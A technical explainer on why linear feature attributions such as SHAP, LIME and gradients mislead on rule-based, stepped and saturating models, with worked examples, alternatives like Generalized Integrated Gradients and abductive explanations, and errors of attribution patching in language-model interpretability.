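# Explaining Rule-Based and Strongly Non-Linear Models: Where Linear Attributions Mislead and What to Use Instead

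## Rules, slopes and the questions an explanation can answer

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of prediction models understandable to people. A prediction model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output, such as a price, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. The entries in the description, such as age, income and number of late payments, are called features, and a description with a value for every feature is called an instance. The input space is the set of all instances the model could receive, including combinations of values that never occur in real data. Much of the field concerns explaining the model's output for a single instance. For example, when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant, a loan officer or a regulator may want to know why.

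The usual explanation is an attribution, which gives each feature one number for its share in the prediction. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) compared the popularity of ten explanation tools on GitHub. SHAP and LIME, which both produce attributions, were the most popular. Attributions are easy to read and plot, but they rely on the assumption that the features made separate contributions that can sensibly be added up, and many models do not work that way. Models made of if-then rules show this clearly, because anyone can work out the right answer for a short rule by hand.

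### Models made of rules

A rule-based model determines its output with if-then conditions. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, write a rule as a product of factors, one for each condition. A factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it fails, so the product is 0 if any condition fails. In their example, the conditions are being at least 18 and under 34 years old, being single or living with a partner but not married, and renting. A person who meets all three gets a 1, which raises the predicted odds of going to bars and nightclubs. A 40-year-old gets a 0 regardless of the other two conditions.

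A rule list checks its rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. A rule set has no order, so it needs a way to resolve conflicts when two rules apply and disagree. A decision tree arranges conditions as a series of forks, and each path from the top to an end point (a leaf) is one rule, with the conditions along the path joined by "and".

Tree ensembles combine the outputs of many trees. A random forest grows large trees on different random samples of the data and averages their outputs. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to improve on the sum of the previous trees. A person can read any single tree, but not the combined model. In Friedman and Popescu's demonstrations, 333 small trees, with about four leaves each, produced roughly 2,000 rules in total.

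Businesses also put fixed rules on top of learned models. In *SMACE*, Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues (2021) describe a phone company that offers a 10% discount if a customer is 45 or younger and a learned model puts the risk of the customer leaving at 0.5 or more. They give two reasons for building systems like this. A company can change a rule overnight but has to retrain a learned model to change a policy inside it, and learned models are bad at respecting hard limits such as a minimum age of 21. In one of their test cases, a customer gets an offer only if five conditions hold, on age, phone usage, local calls, predicted risk of leaving and predicted lifetime revenue. A separate ensemble of boosted trees makes each of the two predictions. An explanation of why a customer got no offer therefore has to cover two unreadable models as well as a short, readable rule.

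### Non-linear, non-additive, non-differentiable

When an attribution misleads, people tend to blame "non-linearity". The word gets used for three different properties, which cause different kinds of trouble.

A function is linear if its output is a constant plus a weight times each feature, as in 3x1 + 2x2. All other functions are non-linear. A function is additive if it is a sum of pieces that each depend on a single feature, whatever shape the pieces have. Otherwise it is non-additive, which means it has interactions. Under Friedman and Popescu's definition, two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For a smooth function, this means that the mixed second derivative, ∂²F/∂x1∂x2, is nonzero somewhere. A function is non-differentiable if it has no slope at some points, such as jumps or kinks. Rules produce jumps separated by flat steps, and the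 slope on those steps is zero.

One-line functions are enough to distinguish the three. In the table, square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside them holds and 0 when it fails.

| Function | Non-linear | Has interactions | Has jumps or kinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x1 + 2x2 | no | no | no |
| x1² + x2 | yes | no | no |
| x1 · x2 | yes | yes | no |
| [x1 ≤ 0.5] + [x2 ≥ 0.6] | yes | no | yes |
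| [x1 ≤ 0.5] · [x2 ≥ 0.6] | yes | yes | yes |

The missing combinations cannot occur, because a linear function is smooth and is a sum of one-feature terms. Any function with interactions, a jump or a kink is therefore non-linear.

Some real models have the same form as the function [x1 ≤ 0.5] + [x2 ≥ 0.6]. A boosted ensemble in which every tree has just one split is a sum of steps, each in one feature, so it is additive even though it has many jumps. Larger trees can also include interactions. Friedman and Popescu measured the difference on simulated data whose target contained a three-feature interaction, a two-feature interaction, one strongly curved but additive term and two linear terms. They scored each model by its average error relative to that of always guessing the median. A linear model scored 0.69, a model that also allowed non-linear one-feature terms 0.61, and a model that allowed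 interactions 0.49. They chose the target themselves, so the proportions do not carry over to other problems, but the results do show that curvature and interaction are distinct and affect error separately.

Curvature is a relatively minor problem when explaining a prediction. For example, a model might compute x1² + x2, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the instance (0.6, 0.1), x1² is 0.36 and its average is 1/3, so x1 raises the output by about 0.027. The value of x2 is 0.1 and its average is 0.5, so x2 lowers the output by 0.4. Together, these contributions exactly explain the difference between the average output (0.833) and the actual one (0.46), and neither depends on the other feature. However, curvature makes slopes an unreliable shortcut for calculating contributions. The slope in x1 at this point is 1.2, and multiplying it by the 0.1 difference between x1 and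 its average gives 0.12, more than four times the true contribution.

Jumps hurt slopes much more, because a slope of zero on a flat step carries no information about the drop at its edge. Interactions are a problem for the very idea of one number per feature: in x1 · x2, the effect of raising x1 is large when x2 is near 1 and nil when x2 is 0, and no single score for x1 can express both. (Sometimes a change of scale helps. The logarithm of x1 · x2 is log x1 + log x2, which is additive. This is one reason why an attribution for a model's probability can look quite different from an attribution for its log-odds.)

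### Where feature scores came from

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues wrote in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) that decision trees were then the only classifiers that came with explanations of individual predictions. For all other classifiers, they proposed using the gradient of the predicted probability at the instance in question, which is a list of slopes, one per feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the same idea to image-recognition networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is highly non-linear, so this argument does not apply to it directly, but a linear function approximates the network near any given image, and the slopes are that function's weights.

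The two tools that dominate today keep the linear form but obtain the numbers differently. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs around the instance. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between the actual output and the average output among the features, using a formula that game theorists devised for dividing winnings among players. The SHAP paper also introduced the name "additive feature attribution" for any method whose explanation is a base value plus one number for each feature present.

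These numbers explain a linear model well. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For the model 3x1 + 2x2 at (0.6, 0.1), with both feature averages at 0.5, the scores are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8. The average output is 2.5, and 2.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 gives the actual output of 2.0. More importantly, the weights 3 and 2 are the same for every input. A reader can use them to work out the effect of changing any feature or combination of features, so it hardly matters which question the reader had in mind.

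That convenience disappears once the model has steps and interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the original LIME paper that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the whole family of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a set of scores is meaningful only relative to choices such as which average or reference input it starts from. They also define attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into per-feature amounts, and count it as only one of several kinds of explanation.

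### One rule, one instance, four questions

Lopardo and colleagues tested explanation methods on a rule with three features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

> output 1 if x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.6 and x3 ≥ 0.2, otherwise 0

One of their instances, (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), gets output 0 because its x1 is too high and its x2 is too low, though its x3 meets its condition. The rule is non-linear, with interactions and jumps. Raising x2 from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't change the output while x1 is 0.6, but it would change the output from 0 to 1 if x1 were 0.4.

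"Why did this instance get a 0?" sounds like one question. It can mean at least four:

- What guaranteed this output?
- What would have to change to get the other output?
- How much did each feature move the output from its average?
- Which feature lies nearest its threshold?

The literature disagrees about which of these questions counts as "why". Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask of AI systems, collected in interviews with 20 designers. They sort the questions into nine groups, including "why", "why not", "how to be that" and "how to still be this", and suggest feature-importance scores as a way to answer "why". For Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a "why" question calls for a set of features whose values are enough to determine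 the prediction, whereas scores measure relative importance. The distinction matters little on a linear model, but on the example rule the two readings give different answers, so it seems safer to drop the word and ask the specific question.

**What guaranteed this output?** Either failed condition alone guarantees 0. If x1 stays at 0.6, the output is 0 whatever x2 and x3 are. If x2 stays at 0.1, the output is 0 whatever x1 and x3 are. Each of these fixed values is an abductive explanation, a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. "Smallest" means that no smaller part of the set gives the guarantee, as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) explains. Fixing both x1 and x2 also guarantees 0, but the pair is not an abductive explanation because either value alone is enough. A feature is relevant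 to the prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, so x1 and x2 are relevant here and x3 is not.

A guarantee for the exact value x1 = 0.6 applies to almost no other inputs. Widening it to "if x1 > 0.5, the output is 0" gives a rule that applies to half of all inputs, a share called the rule's coverage. A rule's precision is the share of the inputs it covers for which the model gives the explained prediction, which is 100% here. The rule "if x2 < 0.6, the output is 0" has the same precision and a coverage of 60%. Explanations with a precision somewhat below 100% can still be useful, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) treats such probabilistic versions alongside the strict ones, but their precision should be compared with how often the model gives the same prediction across all inputs. The rule "if x3 ≥ 0.2, the output is 0" has a precision of 80%, which is lower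 than the 84% of all inputs for which the model gives 0.

**What would have to change?** Both x1 and x2 must change for the output to reach 1. Together they form a contrastive explanation, a smallest set of features whose change can alter the prediction when all others stay fixed. Changing both is not always enough, since moving x1 to 0.55 and x2 to 0.3 leaves the output at 0. A counterfactual is a specific altered input, usually close to the original, that receives a different prediction. The nearest one here is (0.5, 0.6, 0.4). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) popularised counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of an applicant whom a bank turned down on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. They add that the nearest counterfactual is not always the most helpful, since some features are harder for a person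 to change than others.

Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation, because a change that left some guarantee untouched could not alter the output. Ignatiev and colleagues consider a model with three yes-or-no features that returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 is 1. At the instance (1, 0, 0), the model returns 0, x2 and x3 together guarantee that output, and changing either one overturns it. In the example rule, by contrast, one feature guarantees the output and two must change to overturn it. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) uses the relationship between the two kinds of explanation in algorithms that compute one from the other.

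**How much did each feature move the output from its average?** The average output is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, and SHAP's formula splits the drop from 0.16 to 0 into about −0.087 for x1, −0.087 for x2 and +0.013 for x3. When Lopardo and colleagues ran the SHAP software on the rule, it returned −0.08, −0.08 and 0.02. So x3 gets some credit, although it is irrelevant in the sense above. The arithmetic is right, because someone who learns only that x3 passes should expect a slightly higher output. But these values depend on the other inputs. If only a tenth of them had x1 at 0.5 or below, the average would be 0.032 and SHAP would have a fifth as much to divide, even though the rule, the instance and the guarantees would be the same.

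**Which feature lies nearest its threshold?** x1 is nearest, at a distance of 0.1, followed by x3 at 0.2 and x2 at 0.5. Lopardo and colleagues think an explanation should show this, and they object that SHAP and LIME both give x1 and x2 identical scores. Their own method gives x1 the larger score because the decision is, in their words, more sensitive there. The objection is fair if the reader wants to know about near misses, but it is less convincing as a general criticism of the tie, because moving x1 across its threshold changes nothing while x2 still fails. For someone trying to get a 1, x2 is the bigger obstacle, since it is five times as far from its threshold. Distances also need a common scale to be compared, which is easy when every feature runs from 0 to 1 but harder when one is a year of age and another is a thousand pounds of income.

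A correct answer to one of these questions can therefore harm a reader who needed the answer to another. Wachter and colleagues list three things a person may want from an explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a better result next time. Suppose the example rule decides on loans, and the bank tells a rejected applicant that x1 = 0.6 was enough to rule the loan out. This is true without exception. The applicant appeals and proves that the bank recorded x1 wrongly and it should have been 0.4, but the bank refuses the loan again because of x2.

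## Using gradients on models with steps and saturation

Each slope in a gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and all the others stay fixed. Gradients are popular partly because they take little compute. For a neural network, one backward pass (a calculation also used in training) produces the slopes for all features.

The gradient of the example rule is (0, 0, 0) at the instance (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) and almost everywhere else. The inputs that get a 1 fill a box, with x1 from 0 to 0.5, x2 from 0.6 to 1 and x3 from 0.2 to 1. The output is constant inside the box and constant outside it, so a tiny step changes nothing. The gradient is undefined on the faces at x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.6 and x3 = 0.2, because crossing one changes the output by 1 however small the step, and the ratio of change to step grows without limit as the step shrinks.

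A gradient of zero is correct here, because a tiny change to one feature would not change this output. But the gradient is also zero for an input that narrowly misses one threshold, an input that misses all three by a wide margin, and an input that gets a 1, so it doesn't help answer any of the four questions in the previous section.

### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients uses slopes along a whole route to the instance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it for neural networks. It has four steps:

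1. Choose a reference input, the baseline. For images this is often an all-black picture.
2. Draw a straight line from the baseline to the instance, and compute every feature's slope at many points along it.
3. Average the slopes for each feature.
4. Multiply each average by the distance that the feature travelled from baseline to instance.

In symbols, with baseline x′ and instance x, the score for feature i is

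> (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Take the function x1 · x2, with a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) and an instance of (0.6, 0.1). The slope in x1 equals the value of x2, which averages 0.3 along the straight line from the baseline to the instance. x1 changes by 0.1, so its score is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The slope in x2 equals the value of x1, which averages 0.55, and x2 changes by −0.4, so its score is 0.55 × (−0.4) = −0.22. The scores add up to −0.19, which is the change in output from 0.25 to 0.06. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change.

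The theorem requires the output not to jump along the path. In the example rule, a baseline of (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) meets all three conditions, so its output is 1. On the path from this baseline to the instance, the output falls to 0 at a single point, two-sevenths of the way along, where x2 drops below 0.6. All the slopes are zero everywhere else, so the integral is zero and each feature gets a score of 0. The scores therefore account for none of the difference in output.

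The stated condition is easy to misread because part of it is in a footnote. The proposition in the original paper requires a function that is "differentiable almost everywhere", and the example rule meets that requirement. The footnote adds that the function must be continuous everywhere and that its slopes must be integrable. Kinks are therefore harmless, and common network parts such as the ReLU (which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise) are fine, but jumps on the path are a problem. Anyone who receives a set of Integrated Gradients scores can check for this failure by comparing their sum with the difference in output.

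### Smoothing the steps

One tempting fix is to replace each hard condition with a smooth one. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) rises gradually from 0 to 1, so σ(20(0.5 − x1)) is a soft version of "x1 ≤ 0.5" with a steepness of 20. Multiplying three such factors gives a soft version of the example rule, which has a slope everywhere. At the instance:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from threshold | 0.1 (fails) | 0.5 (fails) | 0.2 (passes) |
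| Value of its sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.000045 | 0.98 |
| Size of the slope | 0.00009 | 0.00011 | 0.000002 |

The feature with the largest slope is x2, even though x1 is nearest its threshold, so the largest slope doesn't identify the nearest feature. This happens because the features interact. The sigmoid for x1 is fairly steep at this point, with a slope of about 2.1, but the product multiplies that slope by the tiny factor for x2. At any steepness, the slope for each feature is the steepness times the output times one minus its own sigmoid, so the feature that fails its threshold by the most always has the largest slope.

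Smoothing restores completeness, at least for the smoothed rule. Between the same two points as before, its output falls by 0.85, and Integrated Gradients attributes −0.19 to x1 and −0.66 to x2. But this split partly reflects the smoothing, because it depends on the steepness. At a steepness of 100, the part attributed to x1 shrinks to less than 0.02, and in the limit the whole change is attributed to x2.

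### Crediting the jumps directly

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, also started from a limit of smooth approximations. They worked at ZestFinance, a lending-technology company, and wanted to explain loan decisions made by combinations of decision trees and neural networks. They point out that different sequences of approximations to the same jump can give different credits, so a limit alone doesn't determine the credits. They add axioms to pick out one answer, such as the requirement that changes to the model away from the path must not affect the credits.

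The resulting method finds every point where the straight line crosses a threshold. It integrates slopes over the continuous stretches as usual, and at each crossing it gives the whole jump to the feature whose threshold is crossed. If the line crosses several thresholds at the same point, the method averages over the orders in which the features could cross, as Shapley values do. On the example rule, with the same baseline as before, x2 gets −1 and the other features get 0, so the scores again add up to the change in the model's output.

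The method assumes that every jump occurs at a threshold on a single feature. This holds for ordinary trees but not for models with conditions such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The method also needs the threshold values, which requires access to the model's internals. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) describes an algorithm that finds where the path crosses thresholds by working down each tree and splitting the path wherever the two ends of a segment go to different branches.

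The larger problem is how to interpret the scores. With a baseline of (0.45, 0.9, 0.4), for which the model also outputs 1, the path crosses the threshold for x1 first, so the entire −1 moves from x2 to x1. In practice, users average over many baselines. Averaging over all inputs for which the model outputs 1 gives −0.08 for x1 and −0.92 for x2, because the instance is only just past the threshold for x1, so most paths cross it late. x1 therefore gets almost no credit, even though x1 = 0.6 guarantees the output by itself.

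The attributions also depend on how each feature is scaled. If the model received x2³ instead of x2, with the threshold changed from 0.6 to 0.216, it would make the same decisions. But the path from (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) would now cross the threshold for x1 first, and all the credit would go to x1. Shapley values computed by swapping in baseline values don't depend on scale in this way. Ward and colleagues acknowledge the problem but still prefer the straight line when there is no better choice of path, because it tends to stay closer to the training data. In their experiments with missing data, it also gave more consistent scores.

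*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses actual changes in output instead of slopes. It divides each feature's change into small steps, records how the output changes at each step, and averages over the possible orders of the steps. The scores add up to the full difference in output even if the model jumps. On the example rule, from (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), one step per feature gives −0.5 to both x1 and x2. Three steps give −0.2 and −0.8, and the scores approach 0 and −1 as the steps get finer, so the number of steps is another choice to report. Categories such as "renting" have no values in between, so the method blends the model's outputs at the two endpoints.

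Several of these methods come with a proof that only they satisfy some list of axioms, but it would be a mistake to rely on these proofs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that an original uniqueness claim for path methods was false as stated. The claim relied on an economics theorem about costs that never fall as demand rises, but a network's output can fall as a feature increases. Adding an axiom repairs the proof. Ward and colleagues say the uniqueness claims are irrelevant for most applications.

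### Flat and jagged networks

Neural networks usually have no jumps, so Integrated Gradients can keep its guarantee on them. Plain gradients can still fail because of saturation, where the output has levelled off at the instance. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although x accounts for the entire rise. Integrated Gradients correctly attributes the rise to x. The slope is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

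The opposite problem is a slope that changes too fast. A ReLU network is linear within each of a great many small regions, and its slopes can change abruptly from one region to the next. An exaggerated example is a zigzag function whose slope alternates between 11 and −9 over tiny equal stretches. The function rises by 1 for each unit of x, but neither slope is close to 1. The average slope along the whole path is exactly right, but software only samples points on that path. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using 20 to 300 points. If the points fall on the two kinds of stretch at random, the typical error is about 2.2 with 20 points, more than twice the true answer, and about 0.6 with 300.

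According to Lundstrom and colleagues, researchers generally blame such fluctuations, which they call shattered gradients, for the speckled look of Integrated Gradients on images. Proposed remedies include averaging the scores over noisy copies of the image and bending the path to avoid the noisiest regions. Both slightly change the question, because the scores then describe a set of nearby images or a different path. A black baseline causes a separate problem because black pixels match it and so always score zero, even when they belong to the subject of the picture, such as a blackbird.

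### Attribution patching in language models

Researchers use the same shortcut to study the inside of a language model, and it fails in the same ways. Here the "features" are internal components, such as attention heads, which move information between words, and neurons, which transform it. The numbers a component produces on a given text are called its activations.

Activation patching measures how much a component matters by replacing its activation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. The first gives the city as Barcelona and leads the model to name Spain as the country, and the second uses Beijing and China. The researcher runs the first prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the second, and records how far the probability of "Spain" falls. Every component needs a separate run, and a model with 70 billion parameters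 has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to each activation, computed on the first prompt, by the difference in that activation between the two prompts. This treats the rest of the network as linear, which is only safe if the replacement is small or the network is nearly linear.

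Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared the estimates with true effects in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two ways the estimates missed important components, one of which is saturation. An attention head divides its attention among words in shares that add up to 1. When nearly all of it is on one word, the slope is close to zero, even though swapping in an activation from another prompt can move the attention elsewhere. Their fix recalculates the attention shares exactly and uses slopes only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra runs.

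The other problem is cancellation, where a component pushes the output one way directly and the other way through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimate far too small. Their fix repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Of the three neurons whose estimates this most clearly corrected in one test, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effect, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its underestimate must have a different cause. Even without the fixes, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, but their tests relied heavily on single pairs of prompts.

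Later work suggests that the trouble is more widespread. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. It ran from 7% to 69%. Most of it came from curvature in the later layers, which was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself and almost uncorrelated with it. They therefore add a correction for the curvature of the whole remaining network, either once or in five smaller steps:

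| Model and task | Uncorrected | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correction works well there in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M a single correction overshoots and doubles the error, and on factual recall the errors stay large whatever the number of steps. (Nor would it help with the example rule, where the curvature is zero on the flat steps as well.)

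Such errors can change conclusions about how a model works. In GPT-2, one attention head already known to detect repeated words had the 7th largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction raised it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also offer a warning score, the size of the curvature term relative to the estimate. In one test on Pythia-410M, their recommended cutoff flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which estimates to recheck than which to discard.

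Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components, take the median error and shift all the unmeasured estimates by it. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Errors also recur across prompts, so corrections can be learned from earlier ones. These corrections cut the error in components' average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, but on the name task they increased the error in one model's averages by 52%.

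Another option is to average slopes along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version for connections between components, for cases where the slope on the original prompt is misleadingly flat. Zhang and Wang found that a version for individual heads was about as accurate as their five-step correction on most of the smaller models. However, they estimated that it would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more.

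### When one replacement at a time is not enough

All of these corrections try to estimate the effect of replacing one component while leaving the others alone. Even an exact measurement of that effect can be uninformative. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a small example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which is the saturation function from above with a second input. If x and y are each 0 or 1, it returns 1 when at least one of them is 1. When both are 1, the slopes are zero, and setting either input alone to 0 changes nothing. The output changes only if both are set to 0.

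The example rule behaves the same way at the instance, where repairing only x1 or only x2 is useless. Starting from (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), by contrast, all the conditions hold, and spoiling either x1 or x2 is enough to change the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through the equivalent choice in a network. Researchers can insert corrupted activations into a normal run (noising) or restore normal activations in a corrupted run (denoising). The two directions find different things:

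| How two components combine | Noising, one at a time | Denoising, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| AND: both are needed | finds both | finds neither |
| OR: either is enough | finds neither | finds both |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to automated searches for circuits, the sets of connections that produce a behaviour. A search that removes connections one by one and leaves them out will find one side of an OR, because the second side becomes essential once the first is gone. A search based on slopes finds neither side when noising. Most existing searches use noising alone, so Chen and colleagues combined both directions and tested this on GPT-2 small, with three tasks, three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Deleting the combined circuits damaged the model's performance more than deleting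 equally large circuits found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined searches missed fewer backup routes. The difference was greatest for the slope-based method.

They also checked the labels by removing one or two connections at a time. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this was almost guaranteed, since they had labelled a connection OR partly because noising had not detected it. Stronger evidence is that the OR connections came almost exclusively from components already known to do the same job, while AND connections tended to come from components with different jobs. When run on their own, the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues concede that their contribution is largely theoretical so far.

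This kind of redundancy also occurs in real models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that when researchers disable important attention heads, backup heads increase their contribution. If replacing a single component has little effect, the component may be unimportant, or another may be compensating for it. Replacing components in groups can distinguish these cases, but even 20 candidates form more than a million possible groups.

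## Fitting a local linear model: LIME on rules and trees

LIME runs the model on thousands of altered inputs and fits a linear function to the outputs. Some of those inputs fall on the other side of a threshold, so LIME returns nonzero scores for a rule even though the rule's slope at the instance is zero. The meaning of those scores depends on how the software alters the inputs. For tables of numbers, the default method is less local than the "L" in LIME, which stands for "local", implies.

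### The default procedure

The documentation of lime, the software package for the method, lists the default settings, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, spell out the algorithm. For numerical features it has six steps:

1. Cut each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds a quarter of the values.
2. Create 5,000 artificial inputs. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random and draw a value inside it from a truncated bell curve, using the mean and spread of the training data in that bin.
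3. Recode every artificial input as ones and zeros. A feature gets a 1 if its value is in the same bin as the instance's value, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Run the model on the artificial inputs. Give each one the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features that got a 0 and ν is a setting called the bandwidth.
5. Fit a linear function of the ones and zeros to the outputs by weighted least squares. (The software uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, but the penalty is too small to matter with this many samples.)
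6. Report the coefficients, each with its bin, such as "0.50 < x1 ≤ 0.75".

A score therefore describes a range of values, and the instance's exact value only determines which range. LIME also weights the artificial inputs fairly evenly. The default bandwidth is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, so an artificial input that shares no bin with the instance still gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for an input that shares every bin.

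### What the scores converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, the coefficients settle at values that can be calculated from the model, the bins and the bandwidth. The proof assumes that the model's output is bounded, that there is no ridge penalty and that the instance lies within the range of the training data. The formula is simplest when the bandwidth is so wide that all samples count equally. With p bins per feature, it is:

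> score of feature j = p/(p − 1) × (average output with feature j in the instance's bin − average output overall)

This equals the average output of the samples inside the bin minus the average output of the samples outside it.

LIME gives a score of 0, apart from sampling noise, to any feature that a model ignores. If the model is additive, each feature's score depends only on that feature's term in the sum. If the model is linear, the score is the feature's weight times the difference between the mean of its bin and the average of the other bins' means. For the model 3x1 + 2x2 at (0.6, 0.1), with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, LIME's scores are 0.5 and −1.0. SHAP's are 0.3 and −0.8, so the two methods agree on the signs and the order.

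Even on a linear model, though, a feature that matters can score 0. If the range from 0 to 1 is split into five bins instead of four, any x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 falls in the middle bin. That bin's mean is 0.5, and the means of the other four bins also average 0.5, so x1 scores 0 even though it has the larger weight. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran the software on a linear model with ten features, all ten scores vanished when they went from four bins to five. Quartiles and deciles, the two quantile options in lime, have no middle bin, but skewed data can produce the same effect. If the bin means are 0, 1, 3 and 8, the third bin scores 0 because 3 is also the average of 0, 1 and 8. Rerunning the explanation with a different number of bins can reveal the problem.

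### The example rule in four bins

The example rule returns 1 if x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≥ 0.6 and x3 ≥ 0.2, and its average output is 0.16. With evenly spread inputs, the bin edges are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Lopardo and colleagues published the LIME software's scores for two instances where the rule returns 0. The table compares these scores with those from the wide-bandwidth formula.

| Feature and value | Bin | Share of bin meeting the condition | Average output inside | Average output outside | Formula | Software |
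|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0.6 | 0.50–0.75 | 0% | 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| x2 = 0.1 | 0–0.25 | 0% | 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| x3 = 0.4 | 0.25–0.50 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | | | | | | |
| x1 = 0.51 | 0.50–0.75 | 0% | 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| x2 = 0.60 | 0.50–0.75 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| x3 = 0.20 | 0–0.25 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

For the first instance, x1 and x2 tie because no value in either bin meets its condition, so the average output is 0 inside each bin and 0.21 outside it. LIME's samples cover the whole input space, and the scores come from the samples far from the instance. Lopardo and colleagues instead attribute the tie to LIME perturbing the instance in a small neighbourhood where the output does not change, but in that case both scores would be close to 0.

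The second instance is more troubling. Its x3 barely meets the condition but gets a clearly negative score, because it falls in the bin from 0 to 0.25, where four-fifths of the values fail the condition. The score is right for the range "x3 ≤ 0.25", but a reader who applies it to x3 = 0.20 will wrongly conclude that x3 counted against this case. The reverse also happens. An x2 between 0.5 and 0.6 fails its condition but gets a positive score, because most values in its bin pass. Overall, about one input in seven has at least one score with the wrong sign.

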